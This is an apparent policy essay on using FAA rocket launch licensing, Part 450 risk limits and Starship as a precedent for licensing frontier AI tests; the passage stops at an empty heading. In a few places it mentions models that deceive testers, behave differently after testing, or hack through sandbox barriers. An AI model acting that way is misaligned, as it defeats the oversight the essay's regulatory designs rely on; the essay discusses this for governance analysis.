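# FAA Launch Licensing and Starship Mishap Investigations as a Precedent for Frontier AI Tests

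## What the FAA licenses, and what a frontier AI test is

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies airliners and runs air traffic control, also licenses private companies to launch rockets. A launch licence permits a launch or a reentry. The FAA grants one if it finds that the flight will not endanger the public, but it does not determine whether the rocket will work. SpaceX has flown Starship, the largest rocket ever built, 15 times under FAA licences, and several broke up in flight. When a flight goes wrong in one of the ways on a fixed list, the company must investigate under the FAA's supervision and may have to stop flying until the agency lets it resume.

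Companies that develop frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability) also run tests without knowing how they will turn out. Some of those tests can harm people outside the company. A government that wanted to license such tests and find out why some go wrong could use launch licensing as an example. Proposals to model AI regulation on the FAA can draw on its aircraft certification or its launch licensing, which differ a good deal.

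### How launch licensing came to the Department of Transportation

According to the FAA's *Origins of the Commercial Space Industry*, US manufacturers built rockets only under contract to NASA or the Department of Defense between 1963 and 1982. A company that owned a communications satellite had to go to NASA, which bought the rocket and supervised the launch. In the late 1970s the government decided to retire almost all of its single-use rockets in favour of the space shuttle, and in 1983 it stopped paying for their production. The shuttle soon proved unable to fly often enough to carry everything, and some manufacturers began to consider selling launches themselves.

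On 9 September 1982 Space Services, a small Texas venture, launched Conestoga 1 from Matagorda Island, on the state's coast. The 36-foot rocket was assembled from spare parts. *On this day in space! Sept. 9, 1982* recounts that it climbed to 195 miles in a flight of ten and a half minutes and released its only payload, 40 gallons of water, so that crews on the ground could see it. In June 2026 the FAA counted 18 government agencies and 22 federal statutes that Space Services had to deal with to get permission for this one suborbital test. Elizabeth Dole, the Secretary of Transportation, gave a similar figure in a January 1984 speech, saying that companies had to go through as many as 17 agencies.

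Politicians agreed that one agency should take the lead but disagreed about which. The FAA history describes a House bill that would have chosen the Department of Commerce and a Senate bill that would have chosen the FAA, while others suggested the State Department or NASA. In May 1983 President Reagan directed that the government would regulate commercial launches "only to the extent required" by its national and international obligations and by public safety. An interagency group then worked on the licensing process but declined to recommend a lead agency. In November 1983 Reagan chose the Department of Transportation because he thought it understood regulation and had experience of removing it in industries such as airlines and railroads.

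So the regime began as a way to cut paperwork, not as a response to an accident. Its founders worried mainly that the government would stifle an industry that hardly existed yet. An executive order of February 1984 made the department the lead agency, and Congress confirmed and extended the arrangement in the Commercial Space Launch Act, enacted on 30 October 1984. The Act covered licensing, liability insurance, and private companies' access to government launch facilities.

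The executive order had left every other agency's legal powers intact, so the old tangle of requirements might have remained. Congress addressed this in the U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements*, under which any federal legal requirement that applies to a launch is also a requirement for the licence, with some exceptions. The Secretary of Transportation may drop a requirement from the licence by regulation, after consulting the head of the agency concerned, if it is not needed to protect the public, property, national security or foreign policy.

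Private launch companies could not compete with the subsidised shuttle until the loss of Challenger in January 1986 led the government to take most commercial satellites off it. The first launch under a US licence was in March 1989, more than four years after the Act. The Office of Commercial Space Transportation, which issues the licences, moved from the Secretary's office into the FAA in November 1995, and Congress added reentry to its responsibilities in 1998.

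The office still has its two original jobs. It must protect public health and safety, property, and the national security and foreign policy interests of the United States. It also exercises the powers of the Secretary, who must "encourage, facilitate, and promote" private launches and reentries under the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs*. Some people criticize this combination of duties.

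### What a licence covers

Anyone who launches a rocket in the United States needs a licence or a permit, and so does a US citizen or company that launches from abroad. Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on launches, operations, and reentries*, the rule for foreign subsidiaries depends on where they launch and on agreements with the host country. Launches that the US government carries out for itself do not need a licence or permit. The Secretary may also waive the licence requirement when nobody is on board, if the waiver is in the public interest and does not endanger the public or the other protected interests.

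The detailed rules are in Part 450 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA issued Part 450 in 2020 to replace separate rules for different kinds of vehicle, and since 10 March 2026 it has applied to every launch and reentry licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) describes the new rules as performance-based. Under such rules, the agency sets the result that an operator (the company that holds the licence and conducts the flight) must achieve, and the operator proposes how to achieve it.

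Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Launch and Reentry License Requirements* (2020), an operator must get the FAA to accept its proposed method in advance for five matters. These include the analysis of where a failing rocket could come down and the design of a highly reliable flight safety system, which ends a flight before it can endanger the public. The operator may depart from other requirements if it "clearly and convincingly" demonstrates that an alternative provides an equivalent level of safety, but it may not do this for most of the basic safety criteria, which include the limits on risk to the public.

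One licence can cover many flights of the same vehicle or family of vehicles, for up to five years. The FAA can add or change conditions at any time. The licence authorises only flights that follow the statements in the operator's application, so a company that changes its plans may need further approval.

Under Part 450, a licensed launch from a US site begins with the first hazardous preparation that could threaten the public, such as loading propellant or pressurising the vehicle. Designing the rocket, building it and moving it to the pad come before that point. When the launch ends depends on the type of flight. An orbital launch with no reentry ends only after the operator has last exercised control over the vehicle in orbit, everything coming down has landed, and crews have made the hardware and the site safe.

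### From application to decision

An application goes through five reviews, which the Congressional Research Service and the FAA's *The Star Power Behind a Commercial Space Launch License* describe similarly.

| Review | What the FAA examines | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The operator's safety organisation, its analysis of what could fail and where debris would fall, and the resulting risk to the public | Federal launch sites, where they supply safety services |
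| Policy | Effects on national security, foreign policy and treaty obligations | Departments of Defense and State, NASA and others, normally within 21 days |
| Payload | Hazards of the cargo, its lifetime in orbit and its disposal | The same departments; the FAA leaves aside aspects that the Federal Communications Commission or the Department of Commerce regulates |
| Financial responsibility | The largest loss that the flight could reasonably cause, and the operator's insurance against it | Usually an insurer |
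| Environmental | Effects on air, water, wildlife and noise under national environmental law | The public, through disclosure and comment |

The operator also needs a written agreement with the FAA's air traffic organisation about which airspace to close and for how long.

The main review is the safety review, in which the operator bears the burden of proof. The FAA gives safety approval *if* it determines that the company can fly without jeopardising the public. In the policy review, it gives approval *unless* it finds that the launch would jeopardise national security, foreign policy or treaty obligations. An undecided agency would therefore have to withhold safety approval but grant policy approval. A company can also submit its safety case in modules and receive decisions along the way, if the FAA agrees beforehand that it can review the modules independently and in a workable order.

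Congress gave the Secretary 180 days to decide on a licence application, starting when the FAA accepts it as complete enough to review. Before applying, a company must consult with the FAA, and this consultation has no fixed length. The agency then has up to 60 days from receiving the application to accept or reject it for review. If an accepted application turns out to lack information, the FAA can pause the 180-day period until the operator supplies it. After 120 days without a decision, the Secretary must tell the applicant what is causing the delay. After 180 days, the application is not automatically approved, but the Secretary has 30 days to notify two congressional committees of the delay. A company can therefore wait much longer than six months between its first meeting with the FAA and its licence, and some have complained about how long reviews under Part 450 take. The Congressional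 Research Service notes that others expect the new process to become faster than the old one as both sides get used to it.

The rules are changing again. In October, the U.S. Department of Transportation proposed merging three of the required safety analyses into one submission and giving operators more flexibility to show equivalent safety (*Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions*, 2026). In November, it proposed three more rules, two of them on when an operator must abort a flight, and announced plans for a larger overhaul in 2027 (*Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*). The department maintains that none of this lowers the safety standard.

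By June 2026 the FAA had licensed or permitted more than 1,170 launches and reentries. None had injured or killed a member of the public, though this record does not reflect whether the rocket was destroyed.

### Starship

Starship has two stages. A booster called Super Heavy lifts the vehicle off the ground and then separates, and an upper stage, also called Starship, continues towards orbit. SpaceX, which conducts about five of every six US launches, wants to recover and reuse both stages. It has developed the rocket by building prototypes quickly, flying them before it has solved every known problem, and using what it learns from the losses to design the next ones. The complete rocket first flew in April 2023, from the company's site in south Texas, and exploded about four minutes after lift-off.

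Progress since then has been uneven. The 14th flight, on 28 September 2026, was the first to reach orbit, but SpaceX cut it short because an engine shut down early during the ascent. David's *Starship Flight 15* (2026) reported that SpaceX was still waiting for regulatory approval three days before the planned date of the 15th flight. The rocket lifted off on 13 November. SpaceX had hoped to catch both stages in a single flight for the first time, using its launch tower's mechanical arms, but the booster diverted and came down in the Gulf of Mexico, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026). The upper stage released 26 satellites and stayed in orbit overnight. The whole test lasted 22.5 hours, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026).

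### The stages of a frontier AI test

A frontier AI model passes through five stages instead of having a comparable launch day. The danger to outsiders at each stage depends largely on what the model can reach.

**Training** comes first. Developers train the model to predict text from a huge body of writing and code, which produces a very large file of numbers called the model's weights. During this phase, the model's output goes only to a program that scores it. Later, the developers give the model tasks, such as fixing software bugs, and adjust the weights according to how well each attempt went. The model needs tools for these tasks, so it writes commands that a computer carries out, normally inside a sandbox, an environment that the developers have cut off from other systems. If the sandbox is connected to the internet, by design or by mistake, a model still in training can send requests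 to other people's computers.

In **contained evaluation**, staff and sometimes outside specialists test the model for abilities that would be dangerous if misused, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. They also look for behavior that nobody asked for, such as deceiving the tester. The evaluation is supposed to take place in a sandbox too, so that the model attacks only practice targets. A test of hacking ability is hardest to contain when the model is good at hacking.

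**Internal use** is the first stage at which a model routinely acts on real systems. Employees use it as an agent, meaning it carries out a long task by itself and chooses each step based on the last. It may write the company's software, run experiments, search the web and log in to outside services with an employee's credentials. Many copies can do this at once for weeks, and people outside the company may not know the model exists.

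With **limited outside access**, the company lets selected customers, researchers or government testers use the model. The model can then also act on their systems and anything connected to them. **General release** makes the model available to anyone, either as a service the company runs on its own computers or as weights that people can download and run themselves.

Here, "test deployment" means any use of a model before general release, including contained evaluation, internal use and limited outside access. The term excludes training, although a model in training can sometimes reach the same outside systems as one in test deployment. The stages also overlap. Developers evaluate early versions while training continues, employees may start using a model before the evaluations are complete, and a company may keep training a model it has already released.

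This makes it hard to say what an AI licence would attach to. The FAA's rules apply once propellant starts to flow, because that is when outsiders are first in danger, and they don't cover the rocket's design or construction. The corresponding moment in an AI test might be the first connection to an outside system, which can happen during training, during internal use, or when the company believes no connection exists. A Starship flight has a known place and a planned duration, and the operator can warn people to keep clear. An AI agent working inside a company may have no known place or planned duration, and the company may be unable to warn the people it could affect. Still, launch licensing addresses a problem that AI developers share. It lets a company test something that may well fail while the government protects people who have no part in the test. Which parts of a regime built for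 risky test flights would work for risky AI tests?

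## A licence to test compared with a certificate of safety

The FAA grants several kinds of permission to fly, each based on a different finding. Three could serve as templates for AI: the type certificate for an aircraft design, the experimental permit for a suborbital rocket, and the launch licence.

### Three kinds of permission to fly

An airliner needs a type certificate before it carries passengers commercially. The FAA issues one when it finds that the aircraft is properly designed, performs properly and meets minimum safety standards. The manufacturer spends years showing this through analysis, ground tests and flights. For a large airliner, it must show, for example, that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. The certificate covers every aircraft built to that design, but major changes need further approval. Prototypes fly earlier, under experimental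 certificates that keep them away from crowded areas and bar paying passengers.

Congress created the experimental permit in 2004 for companies developing reusable suborbital rockets. Under Part 437 of title 14, the FAA issues one only for research and development, to show that the company can meet licence requirements, or for crew training. The permit lasts a year and is renewable. It allows any number of flights of one design, inside an operating area that may not contain or adjoin a densely populated place. The company must analyse the hazards but does not have to produce the full calculation of public risk that a licence requires, and it may not carry people or cargo for pay. SpaceX flew Starhopper, a single-engine forerunner of Starship, under such a permit in 2019.

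A launch licence allows paid work and flights to orbit, and it rests on a finding about the safety of bystanders. It differs most clearly from a type certificate when people ride on the rocket, because a company that sells seats on a licensed launch must tell each passenger in writing that the US government has not certified the vehicle as safe.

| Instrument | What the FAA must find | What the holder may do | Closest equivalent for an AI model |
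|---|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design meets set safety standards | Put aircraft of that design into passenger service, with further approvals for production and for each aircraft | A finding that a model is safe enough for general release, covering every copy |
| Experimental permit | The hazards are under control and the flights stay inside a suitable area | Fly one design repeatedly for a year, without pay | Permission to run any number of trials of one model in a described environment, with no customers |
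| Launch licence | The public is protected even if the vehicle is lost | Fly for pay, within the terms of the application | Permission for a particular test deployment, on evidence that outsiders stay safe even if the model misbehaves |

The permit's ban on paid work would be hard to apply to AI. Regulators can easily tell whether a rocket is carrying a customer's satellite, but an AI agent used inside a company can earn it money by writing product software while the company studies how the agent behaves. A government that copied the permit would have to decide whether that counts as research. If it does, a developer could run most of its business on an unreleased model under the lighter rules.

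### Amodei's proposal

The best-known call to copy the FAA came in June 2026 from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and would itself be subject to the new rules. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported laws that make developers disclose their safety practices, because nobody could yet say what form the risks would take or how to test for them. Amodei now considered the risks definite enough for binding rules.

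Under the proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control (a model acting in ways its developer cannot direct or stop), and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The tester could be an agency like the FAA or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

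Anthropic (2026) published the details the same month in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each would have to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would have access to the company's most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and would publish its own view of the danger.

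This resembles aircraft certification more than launch licensing, because the tests examine the model's own properties, the model has to meet a standard, and the government's main power is over deployment. A developer would not need permission to train a model or start using it internally, but its six-monthly risk reports would have to cover any internal model substantially riskier than the ones it sells.

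However, the framework leaves out the central feature of a certificate, prior approval. An airliner cannot enter passenger service until the FAA approves its design. Under the enforcement option that Anthropic describes most fully, a developer could release a model unless the agency found a specific violation. The grounds would be missing documents, an evaluator that was unqualified or had too little time or access, or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. One optional safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. The FAA makes its own finding before it certifies a design, so Anthropic's detailed policy is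 weaker than Amodei's analogy implies.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Axios expected critics to accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. OpenAI, a competitor, had offered Congress a different plan eight days earlier, which Khan (2026) examines provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI's plan would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, to evaluate each frontier model before release. The center could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation. Khan concludes that this requirement would bind developers only as far as the center had the staff and tools to keep up with them.

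Others objected to relying on private evaluators. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the government must approve any private assessors and always keep the authority to act when they fail. Amodei also expects the comparison with aircraft to stop holding eventually. The most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material that could be made into a weapon, and Amodei thinks they might then need stricter rules.

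### Drug approval as a rival model

Proposals to license AI are older than Amodei's essay. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) called for safety standards, registration and reporting for frontier models, and considered licences for developing and deploying them as one way to make companies comply. Other writers that year looked to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States, as a model.

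*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the FDA's work as approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to test a product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and uses the test data to decide whether to allow that step. These two powers reinforce each other. The regulator usually demands more evidence than the company would gather for itself, so the company tests more. A drug company also has reason to stay on good terms with the agency, because most of its profit comes from new drugs and it will need the agency's approval again.

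Drug approval combines two steps that the FAA keeps separate: permission to test and a judgment of safety. A company must register a drug with the FDA as an investigational new drug before testing it on people. Trials first check for basic toxicity in healthy volunteers, then for safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA then decides whether the company may sell the drug. An approved drug has something like a type certificate, whereas a launch licence never leads to a finding that the rocket is safe to ride. The drug sequence is attractive for AI because the same model moves from contained evaluation to general release.

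A certificate of safety depends on conditions that frontier AI mostly lacks. Carpenter and Ezell begin with the need for a stable product. A drug's molecule is the same for every patient, so the FDA can pool results from thousands of patients. Developers and customers alter AI models by training them further or connecting them to new tools, and it is unclear when an altered model becomes a new one. Regulators also know roughly what can go wrong with a drug. They have measured liver damage for decades, for example, and can estimate its probability. Nobody has comparable figures for the worst harms from AI, and some of those harms may not have occurred to anyone yet.

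Enforcement is also uncertain, and even the FDA struggles with it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research after approval. AI developers face far less routine scrutiny than drug companies do. But training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data center owners could notice it, and a few large developers would be easier to watch than many small ones.

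Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approving AI models. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the federal government remove products only after they were on sale, review before sale began in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness followed in 1962. AI regulators could also learn gradually, though Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harm might occur before regulators have learned enough.

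### The argument for the launch licence

A type certificate for AI would need the same missing measurements as drug approval. A launch licence seems to avoid the problem, since the FAA can grant one without deciding whether the rocket will work. The argument for treating it as the better precedent has four premises:

1. Frontier AI is too immature for a government to certify.
2. Developers learn what they need to know from tests that may fail.
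3. A regulator can put a limit on the risk to the public whether or not the test succeeds.
4. The developer knows the system best and should therefore do the safety analysis.

If all of these are true, a government should let developers run tests that may fail, provided they first show that the public is protected.

There is good evidence that AI is too immature to certify. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress toward AI that improves itself. Even tests for dangerous hacking and weapons abilities lack common standards. Anthropic concedes that there is not yet a mature set of independent evaluators. But immaturity is a reason to prefer a launch-style licence only if the danger to the public is easier to assess than the safety of the product. Rocket engineers have long been able to calculate where wreckage might land well before they could promise that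 a new design would reach orbit. If AI developers can assess neither, immaturity is an equally good reason to refuse the test.

Some faults will probably appear only in realistic use. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour from a model, tends to cover scenarios that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not allow for a steep enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave well during testing and differently afterwards. This supports letting developers run tests that could go badly, but it gives less support to running them where outsiders could get hurt, since a contained evaluation can also fail and teach the developer something. Developers also learn only from failures they notice, and while a rocket breaking up is obvious, a model that deceives its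 testers may appear to pass.

Developers know more about their models than governments do. Khan points out that evaluating a frontier model requires access to the model, up-to-date methods and skilled staff, and that the government currently has none of these. It does have classified intelligence and weapons expertise, and it could acquire what it lacks. Launch licensing deals with a similar imbalance by making the operator prove its case, and the same rule would suit AI. But a regulator can't use what a developer keeps private. According to Carpenter and Ezell, AI companies have incentives to limit what they share and may not document some of their internal tests. Even the developer, who knows the model best, may not be able to predict what it will do.

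With rockets, a regulator can limit the public's risk separately from the outcome of the test, for physical reasons. A vehicle carries a known amount of metal and propellant, and its pieces can travel only a limited distance. The operator can keep people out of the areas where debris might fall, and a flight safety system can end the flight even when the rocket's guidance has failed. The FAA can check all of this without knowing which engine is likely to break.

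The claim holds for AI in some settings but not in others. A model on a computer with no outside connection is a little like a rocket over empty ocean, because it has few ways to reach anyone, whatever it tries to do. Once the model has a connection, the possible harm depends on its abilities, which are often what the developer is trying to discover. The barrier around the model is also mostly software, which a model that is good at hacking may get through, whereas a rocket cannot work out how to disable its own destruct charges. The danger may also outlast the test. A drug that fails its trials sits on a shelf, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, but someone could steal and use the weights of an unreleased model.

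The argument depends on this limit. A regulator can permit a test of a model that nobody can certify if the developer can show that outsiders are safe whatever the model does. Otherwise, the other three premises count against a licence: the system is poorly understood, the test may well fail, and the main source of information about the system is the company that wants to test it.

The launch licence is therefore a good precedent for tests in which the developer controls what the model can reach, such as a properly isolated evaluation or internal use with a few restricted tools. As the model's access widens, safety depends more on its own behaviour, and the regulator has to assess the model itself, much as it assesses an aircraft's design before issuing a type certificate. General release gives the model the widest access, especially when the developer publishes the weights, because nobody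 can then limit what it reaches. A government might reasonably license early tests as the FAA licenses launches and require something closer to certification before release, although the properties it would need to certify are hard to measure.

### Where US law stands

Federal law requires neither a licence to test an AI model nor a certificate that it is safe. The nearest equivalent is a voluntary framework that agencies must design under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The framework would let developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

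The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models, so officials cannot use that section as the legal basis for a licence. Congress could still create one, and the order elsewhere preserves whatever powers agencies hold under other laws.

The most detailed bill in Congress would license inspectors rather than AI models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Department of Commerce would license independent verification organisations, and the largest developers would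 have to hire one. This requirement would apply to developers that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The FAA does not weigh benefits against risk in this way when it reviews the safety of a launch, so a valuable payload does not entitle the operator to put more people at risk.

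The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The bill ties such a risk to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. This power covers the stages at which developers test their models, which a check before general release would miss. But the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, whereas a launch operator has to justify a flight before it happens. Under the bill, a developer could start a dangerous test without asking permission, and the government could stop it only if it found out in time.

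LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Semafor reported in September that a Senate bill being prepared by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. An earlier Senate proposal, by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, came closer to aircraft certification. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

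In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said it represented the company's June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft adopted some of the framework's weaker options. The government could block a model only if it threatened harm above roughly the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The June framework had listed court enforcement as one possible safeguard against overreach. It also suggested licensing evaluators, but the draft would let them certify themselves.

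Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do but not the harm of leaving it in use. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it could make dangerous models harder to stop than they are now. Hashim thinks the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state law was not precise enough and that it would revise the wording.

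A separate set of promises has no legal force. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December, the companies and the administration's AI task force set the first deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding regulation. As it stands, a company that missed a deadline could carry on testing.

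## How much risk is accepted, and who pays for damage

The FAA's Part 450 rules set numerical limits on the danger to bystanders, so the agency can license a rocket that may well explode. Part 440 requires the operator to insure against any damage that still occurs. Both rules depend on estimates of how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do, which are much harder to make for an AI model.

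### The limits on risk

Section 450.101 of the federal launch rules sets the risk limits (eCFR, *Subpart C—Safety Requirements*). The main one restricts expected casualties, the average number of people a launch would kill or seriously injure. If every launch were at the limit for the uninvolved public, 10,000 launches would cause one casualty on average.

| Who or what could be harmed | What the FAA limits | Limit for each launch |
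|---|---|---|
| The uninvolved public as a whole, apart from people in aircraft | Expected casualties | 1 in 10,000 |
| Neighbouring workers (people doing other jobs at or beside the launch site) as a group | Expected casualties | 2 in 10,000 |
| Any one member of the public | Probability of death or serious injury | 1 in a million |
| Any one neighbouring worker | Probability of death or serious injury | 1 in 100,000 |
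| Aircraft | Probability of a hit by dangerous debris | 1 in a million |
| A critical asset (property that a federal agency owns or depends on and has identified as critical) | Probability that it stops working | 1 in 1,000 |
| A critical payload | Probability that it stops working | 1 in 10,000 |

The individual limit prevents an operator from concentrating the danger on a few people. Under the collective limit alone, one person living near the pad could face a 1 in 10,000 chance of injury if nobody else faced any. With both limits, that much total risk must be spread across at least 100 people.

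Reentry has separate limits for people and aircraft, with the same values as for launch. A vehicle that goes into orbit and comes back, as Starship did on its 15th flight, can therefore reach the collective limit twice, once during launch and once during reentry. The limits apply per launch, not per year, so the total permitted risk grows with the number of flights.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the FAA aims to keep the danger from launches to a small fraction of the risks people accept every day, such as the risk that cars pose to pedestrians. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recounts that the FAA once set separate limits of 0.00003 expected casualties each for debris, toxic gas and blast. To simplify licensing, it replaced them with a single limit of 0.0001, which is roughly their sum.

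### Calculating expected casualties

In its simplest form, the calculation multiplies three numbers:

expected casualties = probability of failure × casualty area × population density

The casualty area is the area within which debris would kill or seriously injure anyone present. Suppose a flight has a 0.002 probability of breaking up over a region with five people per square kilometre, and its debris would have a casualty area of 0.01 square kilometres. The expected number of casualties is 0.002 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which equals the collective limit for the uninvolved public.

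A real analysis repeats this for each way the vehicle could fail, each stage of the flight and each place debris could land, then adds up the results. For Starship's ninth flight, the FAA said the analysis included the people exposed anywhere along the flight path, the probability of failure and the behaviour of the debris, according to Wccftech's *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval On Condition Of $500 Million*.

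Under the formula, an unreliable rocket can get a licence if it flies over few enough people. The hypothetical vehicle could have a 0.5 probability of breaking up and still meet the limit by flying over a region with one person per 50 square kilometres.

The FAA also requires operators to check their assumptions against experience. The safety analysis must use accurate data and be at least as conservative as the results of past mishaps and tests. After each flight, the operator must compare the flight data with its safety analysis and resolve any inconsistency before the vehicle flies again.

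### Rare failures with many victims

Expected casualties are an average, so they do not distinguish between frequent small accidents and rare large ones. A 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring one person and a 1 in 10 million chance of injuring 1,000 people both come to 0.0001 expected casualties.

Part 450 therefore adds a separate protection against high-consequence events. It relies on conditional expected casualties, the average number of casualties if a particular failure does happen, however unlikely that failure is. An operator can meet the requirement in any of three ways:

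- It can use flight abort, relying on its flight safety system.
- It can show that no reasonably foreseeable failure, in any significant period of flight, would cause more than 0.001 conditional expected casualties.
- It can satisfy the FAA that the vehicle has demonstrated enough reliability.

The first invented flight just meets the collective limit, but a failure would cause an average of 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 casualties. That is 50 times the maximum of 0.001, so the operator would need flight abort or a vehicle with a good record. This average, called conditional expected casualties, also determines how good the flight safety system must be. If it is above 0.01, the system must meet the stricter of two standards.

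This part of the rules may soon change. According to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026), the FAA's November 2026 proposals include new ways for operators to show that they have protected the public against accidents with multiple casualties. Comments are due by 9 December. The FAA's *Launch Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee SpARC450 Recommendation Report*, from an advisory committee, had already recommended redefining this protection and reviewing the risk limits.

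### The same limit applied to an AI test

Suppose a government applied the collective limit to a test deployment whose worst failure would cause ten million casualties, perhaps by helping someone release a dangerous virus. The test would meet the limit only if the probability of that failure were at most 0.0001 ÷ 10,000,000, which is 1 in 100 billion.

A developer could not establish such a low probability by running tests without a failure. If a failure has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* reaches 3/*p*. After *n* trials without a failure, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the probability is below 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. To show that the probability is below 1 in 100 billion, the developer would need about 300 billion failure-free trials. The trials would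 also have to be independent and resemble the real test, and the model could not change in the meantime.

This rules out one kind of evidence, but it does not show that the true probability is above the limit. The figure of ten million casualties is also only an assumption. For a test that could harm at most ten people, the probability limit would be 1 in 100,000.

Rocket launches pose a milder version of the same problem. There have been about 1,170 licensed or permitted launches and reentries without a public casualty. By the rule of three, this shows only that the chance of hurting someone is below about 1 in 390 per flight. Even if every flight had been at the collective risk limit, the expected total would have been about 0.12 casualties, so the clean record cannot confirm that the FAA's calculations are right. The calculations are credible because engineers can separately measure how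 often components fail, how far debris travels and how many people live underneath.

An AI developer could also divide the problem into parts. Suppose a model can do harm only by getting through four barriers, each of which fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, all four will fail together once in a trillion attempts, well within the limit. The developer could check each barrier with a few thousand trials.

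Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities assumes that they fail independently, which they may not. A model that can hack through one software barrier probably has a better chance against the next, and one employee with the wrong permissions might disable several. If getting through the first barrier meant getting through them all, the probability of all of them failing would be 1 in 1,000, a billion times higher than under independence. A regulator should therefore ask what could defeat several barriers at once before accepting a very small probability calculated this way.

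The requirement to protect against high-consequence events would be harder to meet than the collective limit. Ten million casualties is ten billion times the maximum of 0.001, and making the failure less likely does not help, because the maximum applies to the casualties expected once the failure has happened. The developer would need either an equivalent of flight abort or a record of reliability, and a new model has no such record.

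*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that if a deployment has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite in a standard risk assessment. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite result, so a limit on expected casualties would forbid the deployment no matter how good its safeguards were. The paper calls for rigorous risk assessment tailored to the context.

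### Why the inputs are missing

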